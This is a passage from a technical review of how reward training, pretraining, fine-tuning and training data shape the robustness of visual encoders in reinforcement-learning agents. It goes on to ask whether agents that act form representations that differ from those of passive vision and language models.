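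Partial fine-tuning usually gave the best balance between adapting to the task and keeping what the encoder had already learned. Jones and colleagues compared the three treatments of each encoder under the hardest shift in each task. Partial fine-tuning had the highest average return in three of these four cases, and frozen DINOv2 did best in the fourth, in the driving task. With three seeds, small differences between the treatments could be due to chance, but chance is a much less likely explanation for the gap between a 106% loss and a 28% loss.

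The from-scratch encoder was also smaller, with 5.1 million parameters compared with 21 million for DINOv2 and 88 million for CLIP. It was a convolutional network, while the other two were vision transformers, and it received smaller images. Given Song and colleagues' results, any of these differences could affect robustness. But the fully fine-tuned DINOv2 had the same size, architecture and image resolution as the frozen one and still failed on the darker table, so those properties were not enough to make an agent robust. The pretrained weights mattered, and so did how much training on the task changed them.

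To check how much of the pretrained features survived fine-tuning, Jones and colleagues tested whether each encoder's features could still identify the contents of ordinary photographs. Accuracy fell sharply with partial fine-tuning and was very poor after full fine-tuning. They also plotted the features of images from the light and dark tables. The frozen encoders mixed the two sets, but the from-scratch encoder put them in separate clusters, so its policy received unfamiliar features as soon as the table changed.

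The comparison shows that an encoder trained on millions of varied images can withstand changes that break one trained on a single table or a single kind of weather. It does not isolate the effect of reward, because DreamerV3's from-scratch encoder is itself mostly self-supervised. Reconstruction might even have contributed to the failure by keeping the table's texture in the features.

Some evidence comes from agents without a world model, whose encoders usually depend more on reward. In their review, Jones and colleagues list at least four studies of these agents in which pretrained encoders improved generalisation. The Bosch study is the only one on their list that found worse generalisation.

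### Pretrained encoders fail too

Some pretrained encoders are far less robust than others, and the ones designed for robots are not the best. In *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023) compared 15 frozen encoders on ten simulated tasks, such as opening a microwave and hammering a nail. They trained policies by behavioural cloning, with three seeds and two camera angles per task, for a total of 60 policies per encoder. They then changed the lighting or textures, or added one, three or nine distracting objects.

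R3M and VIP, both robotics encoders pretrained on first-person video, did best in the training scenes but lost this lead when the scene changed. A small vision transformer trained with DINO on ImageNet photographs did better on average than R3M, VIP and MVP, a third robotics encoder. It also beat them under every type of change except distracting objects in one of the two simulators. Among all the encoders compared, the best one designed for manipulation ranked seventh.

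This is surprising because the robotics encoders were trained on more images, and their videos of people handling objects should resemble the robot's view more closely. An encoder can evidently suit a task well and still depend on scene details that happen to stay constant during training.

Burns and colleagues conclude that the choice of image alterations in training matters more for robustness than whether the training is self-supervised or uses labels. This makes sense, since an encoder that is insensitive to colour should also cope better with a change in lighting. A vision transformer trained to classify labelled photographs was more robust than R3M and MVP, and another did well after training on a version of ImageNet with altered textures. Burns and colleagues also note that DINO and MoCo use a wider range of image alterations in training than masked reconstruction does.

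Architecture also affected robustness. Six of the seven most robust encoders were vision transformers. Burns and colleagues compared transformers and ResNets with the same training and about the same number of parameters. The transformer was much more robust when trained with DINO or with labels, but the two were about equally robust when trained with MoCo.

**Separating objects from the background.** The best predictor of robustness among the vision transformers was a property that none of them had been directly trained to have. In some transformers, the attention maps, which show how much weight the network gives to each image patch, trace the outlines of objects. Burns and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard index,

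$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

where $A$ is the set of pixels that the attention map highlights and $B$ is the set that belongs to the object. The index is 1 if the two sets match exactly and 0 if they don't overlap. Transformers with a higher index kept more of their performance when the scene changed, and the ones with the highest index coped best with added objects. In one example, the attention of MVP moved to a box of sugar that had nothing to do with the task.

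ImageNet accuracy, success in the training scenes and a preference for shape over texture did not predict robustness among the transformers, though a preference for shape looked promising for ResNets. Burns and colleagues also tested the Jaccard index on a real robot picking up a screwdriver, and it correctly predicted which encoder would do better. But they compared only two encoders in that test, so a guess would have had an even chance of being right.

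Dong and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, because their measure of how well features separate objects from the background did not reliably predict success. But they tested policies without changing the scene, and a robot may not need to separate a cup from the background if the background never changes.

Jones and colleagues also found that the Jaccard index predicted returns under their hardest shifts, with correlations of 0.80 for driving and 0.81 for the table task. Unlike Burns and colleagues, they found that ImageNet accuracy predicted returns even better, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.86. The two studies probably differ because Jones and colleagues included fine-tuned encoders, so both measures partly reflect how much each encoder had forgotten. The correlations rest on only two pretrained encoders, each with three levels of fine-tuning. Partial fine-tuning also lowered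 the index but often improved robustness, which the index can't explain.

Burns and colleagues compared pretrained encoders, none of which had learned from a robot's reward. Their results show that pretraining doesn't guarantee robustness, but not how robust a reward-trained encoder would have been in the same scenes.

### Which changes do the damage?

The size of a visual change seems to matter less than whether anything similar varied during training. Swapping a wooden table for a darker one is a small change to a person, but it ruined the from-scratch agent's performance. The Bosch team's agents, which had trained with many background colours, handled new ones much better. One reason, illustrated by the linear example, is that a policy that relies on the scenery loses reward during training only if the scenery changes.

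There is little reason to prefer a frozen encoder for robustness to mild, familiar changes. Under unfamiliar changes, the encoders trained from scratch failed first, the fully fine-tuned ones failed next, and the frozen and partly fine-tuned ones lasted longest. This order comes from one study with two tasks, and no study has tested familiar and unfamiliar changes of matched visual size.

From-scratch encoders may handle changes of position better than pretrained ones. Jones and colleagues point out that a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in the image, so when an object moves, the network's response moves with it. A vision transformer has to learn this from data. They suggest this difference explains why the from-scratch encoder did so well in the easy table test. If they are right, the advantage comes from the architecture rather than the training, and a pretrained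 convolutional network should share it.

The evidence on other geometric changes is thin. The Bosch team varied the sizes of bodies and objects but changed their colours at the same time, so the effects are hard to separate. Moving the camera would be a more demanding test, because it changes the position and apparent shape of everything in view. Burns and colleagues used two camera angles, but they trained a separate policy for each, so they didn't test any policy from an unfamiliar viewpoint.

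## Is reward the cause, or the conditions of training?

The from-scratch agents that failed on the darker table had only seen a light one. Reward training usually involves a single task, images from the agent's own policy, targets that keep changing and a small network, and any of these could make features narrow. Reward by itself is arguably enough to make them narrow, too.

### What reward permits an encoder to discard

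Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. The features $\phi(s)$ are sufficient for optimal values if

$$\phi(s)=\phi(s')\;\Rightarrow\;Q^*(s,a)=Q^*(s',a)\ \text{ for every action } a$$

*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes a theorem that merging states under this condition preserves the optimal policy. Merging also preserves it under a looser condition, where the merged states share only their best action and that action's value. An encoder can therefore minimize a loss that depends only on reward while discarding every other detail.

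This shows what the encoder may discard, not what it will discard. Suppose an agent has to fetch a key and open a door. The key is red or blue at random, and either colour opens the door. Let $p$ be the agent's progress and let $c$ be 1 for a red key and −1 for a blue one. The encoder outputs two features, $p$ and $\beta c$, and the value estimate is $w_p\,p+w_c\,\beta c$. The correct value depends only on $p$, so the colour term adds $\tfrac12(w_c\beta)^2$ to the average loss. Gradient descent in small steps changes the two colour weights at the rates

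$$\frac{d\beta}{dt}=-w_c^2\,\beta,\qquad \frac{dw_c}{dt}=-\beta^2\,w_c$$

These rates keep $\beta^2-w_c^2$ constant, and the smaller weight shrinks to zero. If $\beta$ starts at 1 and $w_c$ at 0.1, $w_c$ falls to 0 but $\beta$ only falls to 0.995. The value estimate no longer depends on the colour, but the encoder still outputs it. If $\beta$ starts at 0.1 and $w_c$ at 1, $\beta$ falls to 0 and the encoder stops outputting the colour.

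Suppose the task changes so that blue keys set off an alarm. A new value layer on the frozen features can learn this in the first case but not in the second, although the reward during training was the same in both.

Some training conditions do push an encoder to discard information. A penalty on large weights would keep shrinking $\beta$ after $w_c$ had reached zero, and an encoder with very few features may have no room for the colour. Reward-free losses also differ in whether they push the encoder to discard information. Masked reconstruction penalises an encoder that loses the key's colour, while SimCLR, which recolours its training images, pushes the encoder to ignore colour.

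### Mixing reward with unsupervised learning

Granato, Cartoni and colleagues (2021), in *A Computational Model of Representation Learning in the Brain Cortex*, varied the share of reward directly. Their network sorts 64 simple images, which combine four colours, four shapes and four sizes. The correct action depends on only one of these attributes, such as colour. A lower layer learns to encode the images before the task starts. The layer above it has 10 or 50 on-off units and learns during the task from a mixture of two rules:

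$$\Delta w=\lambda\,\Delta w_{\text{unsupervised}}+(1-\lambda)\,\Delta w_{\text{reward}}$$

The unsupervised rule makes the network better at regenerating an image from its units. The reward rule makes the units' latest random on-off pattern more likely if the reward was higher than predicted. The table gives the final reward, where 1 is the maximum.

| Weight of the unsupervised rule ($\lambda$) | 10 units | 50 units |
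|---|---|---|
| 1 (no reward) | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 0.001 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 0 (reward only) | 0.90 | 0.93 |

A mixture worked best with both 10 and 50 units. Leaving out reward lowered performance by 0.11 with 10 units but only 0.03 with 50, which makes sense if irrelevant details do harm mainly by taking up scarce units.

The error in the regenerated images rose with the share of reward (correlation 0.68). In the colour task, networks with a large share of reward regenerated shapeless blobs of colour. With reward alone, images that required the same action collapsed towards a single representation. Granato and colleagues conclude that reward causes a progressive loss of information.

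However, the measurement is biased towards that conclusion. The network regenerates an image by running its weights in reverse, and only the unsupervised rule trains the weights to do this. Some of the error could therefore come from poor regeneration rather than missing information. The evidence of collapse has the same weakness, because Granato and colleagues looked for clusters in the regenerated images rather than in the units. Fitting a separate decoder to each network's units would be a fairer test. Granato and colleagues expect reward-heavy representations to generalise poorly to new tasks, but they did not test this.

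### Cutting the reward gradient

In *Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning*, Stooke, Lee and colleagues (2020) removed reward from the encoder's training in standard deep reinforcement learning agents. They stopped the policy and value gradients from reaching the encoder and trained it instead with ATC, the contrastive method that matches each screen with a slightly later one. The encoder learned from images that its own agent collected, so it had no advantage from outside data.

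These agents performed about as well as agents with reward-trained encoders, or better, in all six DeepMind Control Suite tasks. They also matched or beat them in DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D mazes. They did as well in five of eight Atari games, but clearly worse in Breakout and Space Invaders.

The advantage of ATC was largest when rewards were rare. In a laser-tag task, an agent early in training often sees opponents but hardly ever tags one. The reward-trained agent's average score stayed at zero, while ATC learned useful features from images of the opponents alone. In a task where the agent must find an object in a maze, ATC did slightly worse than reward training until Stooke and colleagues more often sampled images associated with high returns. Reward helped there by influencing which images the encoder trained on, although it was not part of the encoder's loss.

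These results show that good control features often don't require a reward gradient. They leave open whether a reward gradient makes features narrow, because Stooke and colleagues did not test how well the reward-trained encoders transfer. Their example images even suggest that reward training can retain irrelevant details. In some, the ATC encoders responded only to the key objects, while the reward-trained encoders also responded to distractions such as the score.

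ATC features can be narrow too. Stooke and colleagues trained an ATC encoder on seven Atari games, then froze it and used it in an eighth. In most cases the agent did worse with this encoder than with one trained on the eighth game, though much better than with a random one. A single encoder trained on all eight games did worse in three of them than encoders trained on one game each, and doubling the number of filters recovered part of the lost performance. No reward gradient had reached the encoder, so these limits came from the data and the size of the network.

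### The same reward with more levels

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton et al., 2020) trained PPO agents on CoinRun with the same reward but different numbers of training levels, from 100 to 100,000, with two agents for each number. The only reward was for collecting the coin at the end of a level. For each agent, two researchers judged whether eight features in a middle layer were interpretable, meaning that each one consistently picked out the same kind of object and affected the value estimate in a sensible way. The table averages the results over both agents and, for interpretability, both researchers.

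| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% |

All the agents completed over 99% of their training levels. The agent trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how long each level takes, and its features focused on background objects. The background doesn't matter in CoinRun generally, but it predicts the value when there are only 100 levels to tell apart. Narrow training data can therefore change which details are useful for a reward-trained encoder to keep.

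The completion rates are strong evidence that varied data makes a reward-trained agent less brittle. The interpretability scores are weaker evidence. For agents trained on 100 levels, individual ratings ranged from 4% to 53%. The researchers could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call their hypothesis that diverse training produces interpretable features "highly unproven".

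They did show that the agent uses at least some of these features. When they edited an agent's weights to remove the effect of a feature that detects buzzsaws, the share of levels it failed because of buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its other failures hardly changed. When they instead made the buzzsaws invisible to the unedited agent, this share was 32.20%, so the network must also detect buzzsaws in other ways.

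CoinRun varies the layout of its objects but draws them from a small set of pictures. The varied layouts did not produce interpretable features at every level of detail. Hilton and colleagues found that the early layers seemed mostly to have memorised particular arrangements of colours. An encoder like this may recognise a coin in any position but fail if the coin is drawn differently.

### Changing targets and missing rewards

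A reward-trained network has to learn new value targets whenever its policy improves or it discovers a new source of reward. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether this makes the network worse at learning. They took a network's current weights, trained it for a fixed number of steps on a new target function $f$, and measured the remaining error:

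$$\mathbb{E}_f\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[(g_{\theta'}(x)-f(x))^2\big]$$

Here $g_{\theta'}$ is the network after that training. If the error grows over a network's lifetime, the network has lost capacity.

Their first experiment involved no reward. They trained a network to reproduce the outputs of a randomly weighted network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. They then repeatedly replaced the random network with a new one and continued training, for a total of 30 targets. Small networks became worse at learning new targets, but networks with around a million parameters became better. Changes in the target can therefore cause capacity loss without any reward, and a large enough network can avoid it.

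Lyle, Rowland and Dabney then tested weights saved at different stages of training DQN and two other value-based agents. In most Atari games, the later weights were modestly worse at learning random targets. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) describes such features as failing to generalise to the value functions of new policies, which amounts to poor transfer within a single task.

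Rare rewards damaged the features more severely. To measure the damage, Lyle, Rowland and Dabney put the features of 5,000 screens into a matrix $\Phi$, one row per screen, and counted the singular values of $\Phi/\sqrt{5000}$ above a small threshold. This count, the feature rank, falls to zero if all the features shrink to zero. The participation ratio would not detect such a collapse, because it stays the same when every feature is multiplied by the same constant.

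The rank stayed higher in Pong, where points are frequent, than in Montezuma's Revenge, where they are rare. In some games with rare rewards, it collapsed. If an agent never finds a reward, the correct value of every screen is zero, so features that are zero everywhere fit its targets perfectly. This may explain why Anand and colleagues' PPO agent, which never scored in Montezuma's Revenge, had a very low probe score there.

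Lyle, Rowland and Dabney found a remedy that leaves the reward unchanged. They added ten linear outputs $g_i$ to the features and trained them to stay close to a multiple $\beta$ of their values at the start of training:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_{i=1}^{10}\big(g_i(x;\theta)-\beta\,g_i(x;\theta_0)\big)^2$$

The added loss contains no new information about the game, but it tended to raise the feature rank and greatly improved the scores of Rainbow and a variant of DQN in Montezuma's Revenge. Giving Rainbow extra random features did not help, so the benefit must come from how the added loss affects learning throughout the network. The loss slowed learning in a few games, such as Asteroids, but making the last hidden layer twice as wide reduced or removed the slowdown.

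### When reward training does better

*Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (Meng Song, 2025) compared PPO with behavioural cloning on navigating to a given point in scans of real buildings. Both agents trained from scratch in four buildings, with 2,000 pairs of start and goal positions in each. The cloned policy had the same architecture as PPO's actor and learned from the shortest paths.

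On familiar pairs, the cloned agent succeeded about 96% of the time and took shorter paths than PPO. PPO did better on new pairs in the same buildings, where it reached the goal 96.75% of the time, and in 14 new buildings. Doubling the number of demonstrations almost eliminated PPO's lead on a score that rewards short paths, but PPO still reached the goal considerably more often.

Song suggests that PPO combines pieces of earlier paths, including failed ones, by temporal difference learning. This is doubtful because the returns in the paper's formula for PPO add up the rewards along a single path. A simpler explanation is the difference in training data. PPO trains on recovering from its own mistakes, while the cloned agent trains only on perfect paths and may not have learned what to do after a wrong turn. PPO also had a dense reward that measured progress towards the goal at every step,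 and without the progress term the agent failed completely. The experiment measures behaviour, not features, so it does not show whether PPO's encoder is better.

Work on multimodal language models, which answer questions about images, measures the encoder. These models connect a pretrained vision encoder to a language model, and the two are trained together. *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (Song, Yun and colleagues, 2025) compares two training methods on the same 20,000 images and questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce a given answer, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to make a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one.

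They then detached the encoders and fitted linear probes to classify ordinary photographs. In one typical comparison, the DPO encoder was 1.83 percentage points more accurate. DPO encoders were also better at identifying which object each image patch belongs to.

But DPO is a weak test of reward. The model doesn't try out answers or receive a reward for them, and it learns from rejected answers that supervised fine-tuning never uses. Song, Yun and colleagues acknowledge that DPO and supervised fine-tuning should receive equal information. Their smaller experiment with GRPO is more relevant, because GRPO samples several answers from the model and reinforces those with above-average reward. GRPO beat supervised fine-tuning 53.94% to 52.01% on photographs and 35.54% to 33.71% on patches.

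Training with reward can therefore improve features for tasks the reward does not measure. But these encoders had already learned from enormous sets of images, and reward only adjusted them. When Song, Yun and colleagues put adapted encoders into new multimodal models, most of the gain came from the supervised stages. For one version of SigLIP 2, an encoder trained on captioned pictures, the average score rose from 52.4 to 54.6 with supervised training alone and to 55.6 with DPO as the final stage.

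*On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies models that first write down what an image shows, such as the digits in a Sudoku grid, and then solve the puzzle. Reinforcement learning with a reward for the correct solution improved transcription less than reasoning. The reward correlated at 0.65 to 1.00 with correct reasoning but only at 0.34 to 0.43 with correct transcription, because an accurate transcription earns no reward if the reasoning then fails.

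Wu and colleagues changed the reward to

$$R=\alpha\,a_p+(1-\alpha)\,a$$

where $a_p$ is 1 for a correct transcription and $a$ is 1 for a correct solution. Giving some weight to the transcription improved it, and in most settings the models also solved more puzzles, by up to 6.0 percentage points. Simply giving the transcription more weight in the policy loss, without changing the reward, made both transcription and reasoning worse. The models therefore needed a reward that depended on what they saw, not just larger updates to that part of the answer.

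*From Seeing to Thinking* (2026) reports a similar result. When models were rewarded directly for correct visual answers, reinforcement learning beat training on captions on visual perception tests, by 77.2% to 75.7% with one model and 80.4% to 79.2% with another. Neither study probed the encoder, so the gains could come from the language model making better use of the same features.

### Weighing the candidate causes

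**Narrow data** is the best-supported cause of brittleness. In CoinRun, training on more levels raised the completion rate on unseen levels from 63% to 99% with no change in the reward. Value learning on 40 Atari games likewise produced features that helped in new games. But narrow data can't explain Anand and colleagues' probe results. ST-DIM also learned from single games, on frames that a trained PPO agent had collected, yet it scored far higher than the PPO encoder.

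Sparse reward is the most convincing explanation for extreme loss of information, where features collapse altogether. It matters much less in games where the agent scores often. It can't explain most of Anand and colleagues' probe results, which stayed low even after the games the agent had failed to learn were excluded.

The digit experiment, which used no reward, shows that training on changing targets reduces a network's ability to learn. The link to lost visual information is less direct, because a network can become slow to learn new values while its features still contain the position of every object.

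**Model size** mostly affects how much harm the other causes do. Large networks avoided capacity loss in the digit experiment, extra units made irrelevant details less harmful in the cortical model, and a wider encoder helped ATC represent eight games. None of these experiments shows that a large reward-trained encoder retains as much about a scene as a self-supervised one of the same size.

Wu and colleagues showed that changing only the content of the reward changes what a model learns to report about an image. Within reinforcement learning, how the loss uses reward also matters, since Halvagal and colleagues found that SARSA(n) groups states as DQN does even though it collects data as PPO does. But there is only limited evidence that a reward for one task removes other information from the encoder. The cortical model is small and its measurement is biased, and Anand and colleagues' result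 could be due to changing targets or to a probe placed too close to the policy output.

A fairly simple experiment could separate two of these explanations. Someone could train a newly initialized copy of a trained PPO agent's network to reproduce the agent's final policy and value estimates on the same frames, keeping those targets fixed, and then probe each layer of both networks for object positions. If the copy's features also lacked the positions, the content of the targets would be the likely cause. If they contained the positions, the changes in the targets during the original training would be a better explanation.

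## Do agents that act form different categories from models that only observe?

If training targets determine what information an encoder keeps, an encoder trained to choose actions should sort scenes differently from one trained only to describe them. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that such differences shrink as models become more capable. They propose that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their architecture, training objective or type of data. They reason that photographs and sentences both record the same world, so a good enough model of either should recover the same structure.

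The rival hypothesis is that agents acting toward goals group things by what matters for action. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) cites two older versions of this idea. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll argued in 1934 that every organism lives in its own perceptual world, and the psychologist James Gibson proposed in 1979 that what an organism can do shapes its perception. For example, an agent that has to hide something might group a drawer with a cardboard box, although they look nothing alike. PPO's grouping of maze positions by their best action fits this idea. The main evidence that reward training leads to different features is the virtual rodent's encoder, which is on average the least similar to the other networks.

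Acting can change features in two ways. A network that chooses actions is trained with different losses from one that only observes, and its actions also determine which images it sees next. Most recent evidence concerns only the losses.

### Why capable models might converge

Huh and colleagues mainly argue that fewer representations work for a hundred tasks than for one, because each task rules some out. Larger networks are also more likely to find the best of those that remain, and deep networks tend toward simple solutions. In a comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more similar to each other.

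They also give a mathematical argument for contrastive learning. Suppose an encoder learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. Under idealised conditions, the best features $x_a$ and $x_b$ for observations $o_a$ and $o_b$ satisfy

$$x_a\cdot x_b=\log\frac{P(o_a\mid o_b)}{P(o_a)}+c$$

where $P(o_a\mid o_b)$ is the probability of finding $o_a$ near a given $o_b$, and $c$ is a constant. Two observations therefore have similar features if they occur together more often than chance. If every event in the world has exactly one image and exactly one description, the probabilities are the same for both, and so are the similarities that an image encoder and a text encoder learn.

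The formula also implies that an agent's behaviour can affect what an encoder learns even when the loss includes no reward. A robot that always turns from the sink to the fridge will see one soon after the other, while a robot that patrols the same kitchen differently may not. Contrastive encoders trained on the two robots' images could then differ in how similarly they represent the sink and the fridge.

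Huh and colleagues limit their convergence claim to systems that must perform well on many tasks. They say a special-purpose system may find shortcuts that have little to do with reality. A serious challenge to their claim would therefore have to come from an agent that learns many varied tasks and still groups scenes in its own way, not from a PPO agent that develops unusual features while learning one game. They also note that robotics has not yet shown the same convergence as vision and language.

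### Convergence weakens at finer detail

The main evidence for convergence between vision and language uses the overlap between nearest neighbours. For each item $i$ in a collection of $n$ items, one finds the $k$ items with the most similar features according to encoder A, and the $k$ most similar according to encoder B. The score is the average share that the two lists have in common:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

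The score is 1 if the lists always match and about $k/n$ if they are unrelated. Huh and colleagues computed it on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia with $k=10$. Better language models matched vision models more closely, but the highest score was only 0.16, and the researchers left open whether that counts as strong agreement.

Koepke and colleagues repeated the test with more pictures to choose neighbours from. The table gives the overlap between DINOv2 and a language model.

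| Pictures to choose from | 10 nearest neighbours | Single nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

In a small collection, the closest match to a picture of a car may be the only other car, so both models choose it. In a large one, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues kept $k$ at 1% of the collection's size, agreement stayed stable as the collection grew. The models therefore share broad categories but order the items within them differently.

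A larger collection doesn't inevitably cause this decline, since pairs of models that work with the same kind of data, such as DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. Missing detail in the captions doesn't fully explain the gap. When Koepke and colleagues used longer descriptions of ImageNet photographs, agreement between vision and language improved at first but levelled off at 100 to 250 words. At that length, agreement was 83–92% of that between vision models as measured by CKA, but only 51–58% as measured by RSA. This fits CKA's emphasis on the directions of largest variance, since three of them were enough to produce the best match.

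The original trend has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent ones with better scores on reasoning tests no longer match vision models more closely.

The agreement between vision models is the more relevant result for encoders that all take images as input, and it held up fairly well in the larger test. But those models all learned from collected images, without acting. The results suggest looking for an effect of acting within categories. An agent and a passive model could both classify a picture as a kitchen but differ in which kitchens they represent as similar, and a small test set would miss the difference.

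### Instructions learned through action

Milano and Nolfi (2026), in *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, compared a model that produces actions with models that learned from text or captioned pictures. Their agent acts in BabyAI, a simulated grid world with balls, boxes, keys and doors. It receives a written instruction and an image of the area in front of it, then chooses among six actions, such as turning left or picking something up. The 108 instructions combine six phrases ("go to", "move towards", "pick up", "escape from", "stay away" and "avoid") with three objects and six colours.

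The agent learned from 10,000 demonstrations by a program that can carry out any instruction. Milano and Nolfi trained ten copies, which succeeded in up to 95% of the escape tasks and 85% of the others. One part of the network turns each instruction into 128 numbers. That part started with no knowledge of language, so only the demonstrations shaped the numbers.

Milano and Nolfi then measured how closely the agent's nearest neighbours for each instruction matched those of other models. They used precision at $k$, the same neighbour overlap as above, with $k=15$. They report an overlap of 0.70 to 0.73 with three language models (Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek) and with BLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, though their detailed results give 0.66 to 0.70. The overlap was only 0.31 with CLIP and 0.35 with BERT, an older language model trained to fill in missing words.

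A score of 0.70 is less impressive than it sounds, because a list of 15 neighbours covers a large share of the 108 instructions. Suppose two models agree only that instructions with the same phrase belong together. Each instruction then has 17 close neighbours, and if the models order those 17 independently, the expected overlap is $k/17$. The same holds if both models group by colour instead. The table compares this expected overlap with the measured scores.

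| Neighbours counted ($k$) | Agent and the four best-matching models | Agent and random vectors | Imaginary pair that shares one grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04–0.07 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.24–0.25 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.46–0.47 | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| 15 | 0.66–0.70 | 0.13 | 0.88 |

A single shared grouping would be more than enough to produce the measured scores at 5, 10 and 15 neighbours. The agreement is real, since shuffling the instructions never produced such high overlaps, but it could be very coarse. Milano and Nolfi use the overlap among the three language models, 0.83 to 0.93, as a standard of comparison, but even that is about what the imaginary pair would score.

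A second measure gives a weaker result. Milano and Nolfi rotated the agent's vectors to fit each model's as closely as possible and measured the remaining mismatch, which is about 1 for random vectors. The mismatch was 0.75 to 0.80 for the three language models and above 0.85 for BLIP, so BLIP's good match depends on the measure.

The experiment is also a poor test of the rival hypothesis, because in this world instructions with similar meanings call for similar behaviour. "Avoid the red ball" and "escape from the red ball" should be neighbours whether the model groups instructions by meaning or by action. A better test would use instructions that have similar meanings but require different movements.

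The experiment also shows little about vision. The vectors are features of instructions, which the network computes before it combines them with the image. Part of the image encoder had already learned from ImageNet photographs. The agent learned by behavioural cloning from another program's play, although Milano and Nolfi describe it as learning through interaction. It received no reward, and its choices did not affect what it saw during training.

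### World models built on different encoders

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, asked whether models that predict the effects of actions become more alike. They froze several pretrained encoders and trained a separate predictor on each. Each predictor learns to predict the features of the next image from the features of recent images and the actions taken. Each has six transformer layers, and the researchers compared the activity inside those layers, again by neighbour overlap.

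They used five simulated environments, including steering through a maze, pushing a block, and handling a rope. A planner then used each predictor to choose actions that would lead to a goal image. They compared all the other predictors with the one built on the smallest DINOv2 encoder, which gave the best planning results overall. The table gives planning success in three of the environments after ten passes through the training data. SigLIP, like CLIP, learned from captioned pictures.

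| Frozen encoder | Maze | Pushing a block | Passing a wall | Similarity to the reference during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (small) | 100% | 90% | 90% | Reference |
| SigLIP | 100% | 68% | 86% | Rises in most environments |
| MAE | 88% | 72% | 56% | Rises in most environments |
| ResNet | 76% | 26% | 30% | Stays low |

The encoders were frozen, so the growing similarity must come from the predictors. Li and colleagues checked that it didn't just reproduce similarities already in the encoders. After one pass through the data, the predictors were usually less alike than their encoders. By the tenth pass they had often become more alike, but most had not moved back towards their own encoders' features.

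According to Li and colleagues, the ResNet didn't converge with the others because its architecture is convolutional. Its poor planning could also explain this, since Huh and colleagues expect only capable models to converge. But planning success isn't closely related to similarity. In the maze, the larger DINOv2 models succeeded only 72–74% of the time, yet their predictors resembled the reference more than SigLIP's did.

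To test whether similar predictors are interchangeable, Li and colleagues joined the first three layers of one to the last three of another and trained small networks to translate between them. DINOv2's first layers joined to SigLIP's last layers succeeded in 90% of maze trials and 62% of wall trials. With MAE's layers first, success in the wall task fell to 2% or zero. The translating networks could have learned some of the task themselves, so even the good results don't prove that the original layers represented the world the same way.

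Training for up to 50 passes did not bring the predictors steadily closer together. This counts against the strong version of the hypothesis, which says that models approach a common endpoint. The results better support the weaker claim that learning to predict the same environment makes some models more alike for a while.

None of these networks learned from reward. The predictors received actions as inputs but didn't choose them. Learning the effects of actions can organise features even without a goal. Fang (2026) found in *Emergent Semantic Representations in World Models through Physical Interaction without Linguistic Supervision* that a small world model trained on random movements reflected an agent's position better than an untrained encoder did. Neither study shows whether an encoder trained to earn reward would develop the same structure.

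### Features that match a robot's movements

A more direct test of the rival hypothesis is whether scenes that call for similar movements have similar features. Xie, Qian and colleagues (2026) test this in *Sensorimotor Alignment* with recordings of robot arms. They take one image and the written instruction from each recording, and average the model's features for both. They also take the gripper's position, angle and opening over the next steps. They find each recording's nearest neighbours by features and by movement, allowing for differences in speed. Their score, called sensorimotor alignment, is high when the two sets overlap.

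Across 12 models that turn images and instructions into robot actions, alignment correlated with success on simulated tasks at 0.72 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.91). For five policies on a real robot, the correlation was 0.83, but with so few policies the interval is wide, from about −0.2 to 0.99.

Xie and colleagues also measured eight models that answer questions about images, before the models were trained on robot data. The models' alignment correlated at 0.68 with the success of the robot policies later built from them, while their scores on visual questions barely correlated with that success (−0.15). Passive training can therefore produce features that partly match the structure of movement, though how well they match varies between models. Eight models are too few to establish the size of the effect.

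The most informative comparison involves only two models, which started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same robot demonstrations. One kept its image encoder frozen, and it had 41% lower alignment and 40% lower success than the other. Both trained on the same images, so the difference must come from letting the action loss change the encoder. That loss seems to have moved scenes with similar movements closer together, which resembles PPO's grouping of states by action.

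Xie and colleagues present their results as an extension of the convergence hypothesis, treating movement as another view of the same reality. The results fit the rival hypothesis at least as well, since it also predicts that features useful for control will group scenes by movement. Testing whether training on actions makes an encoder more or less similar to good passive encoders would separate the two. Convergence would gain support if the features came to match both movement and passive encoders better, and the rival would gain support if they matched movement better only by becoming less similar to passive encoders.

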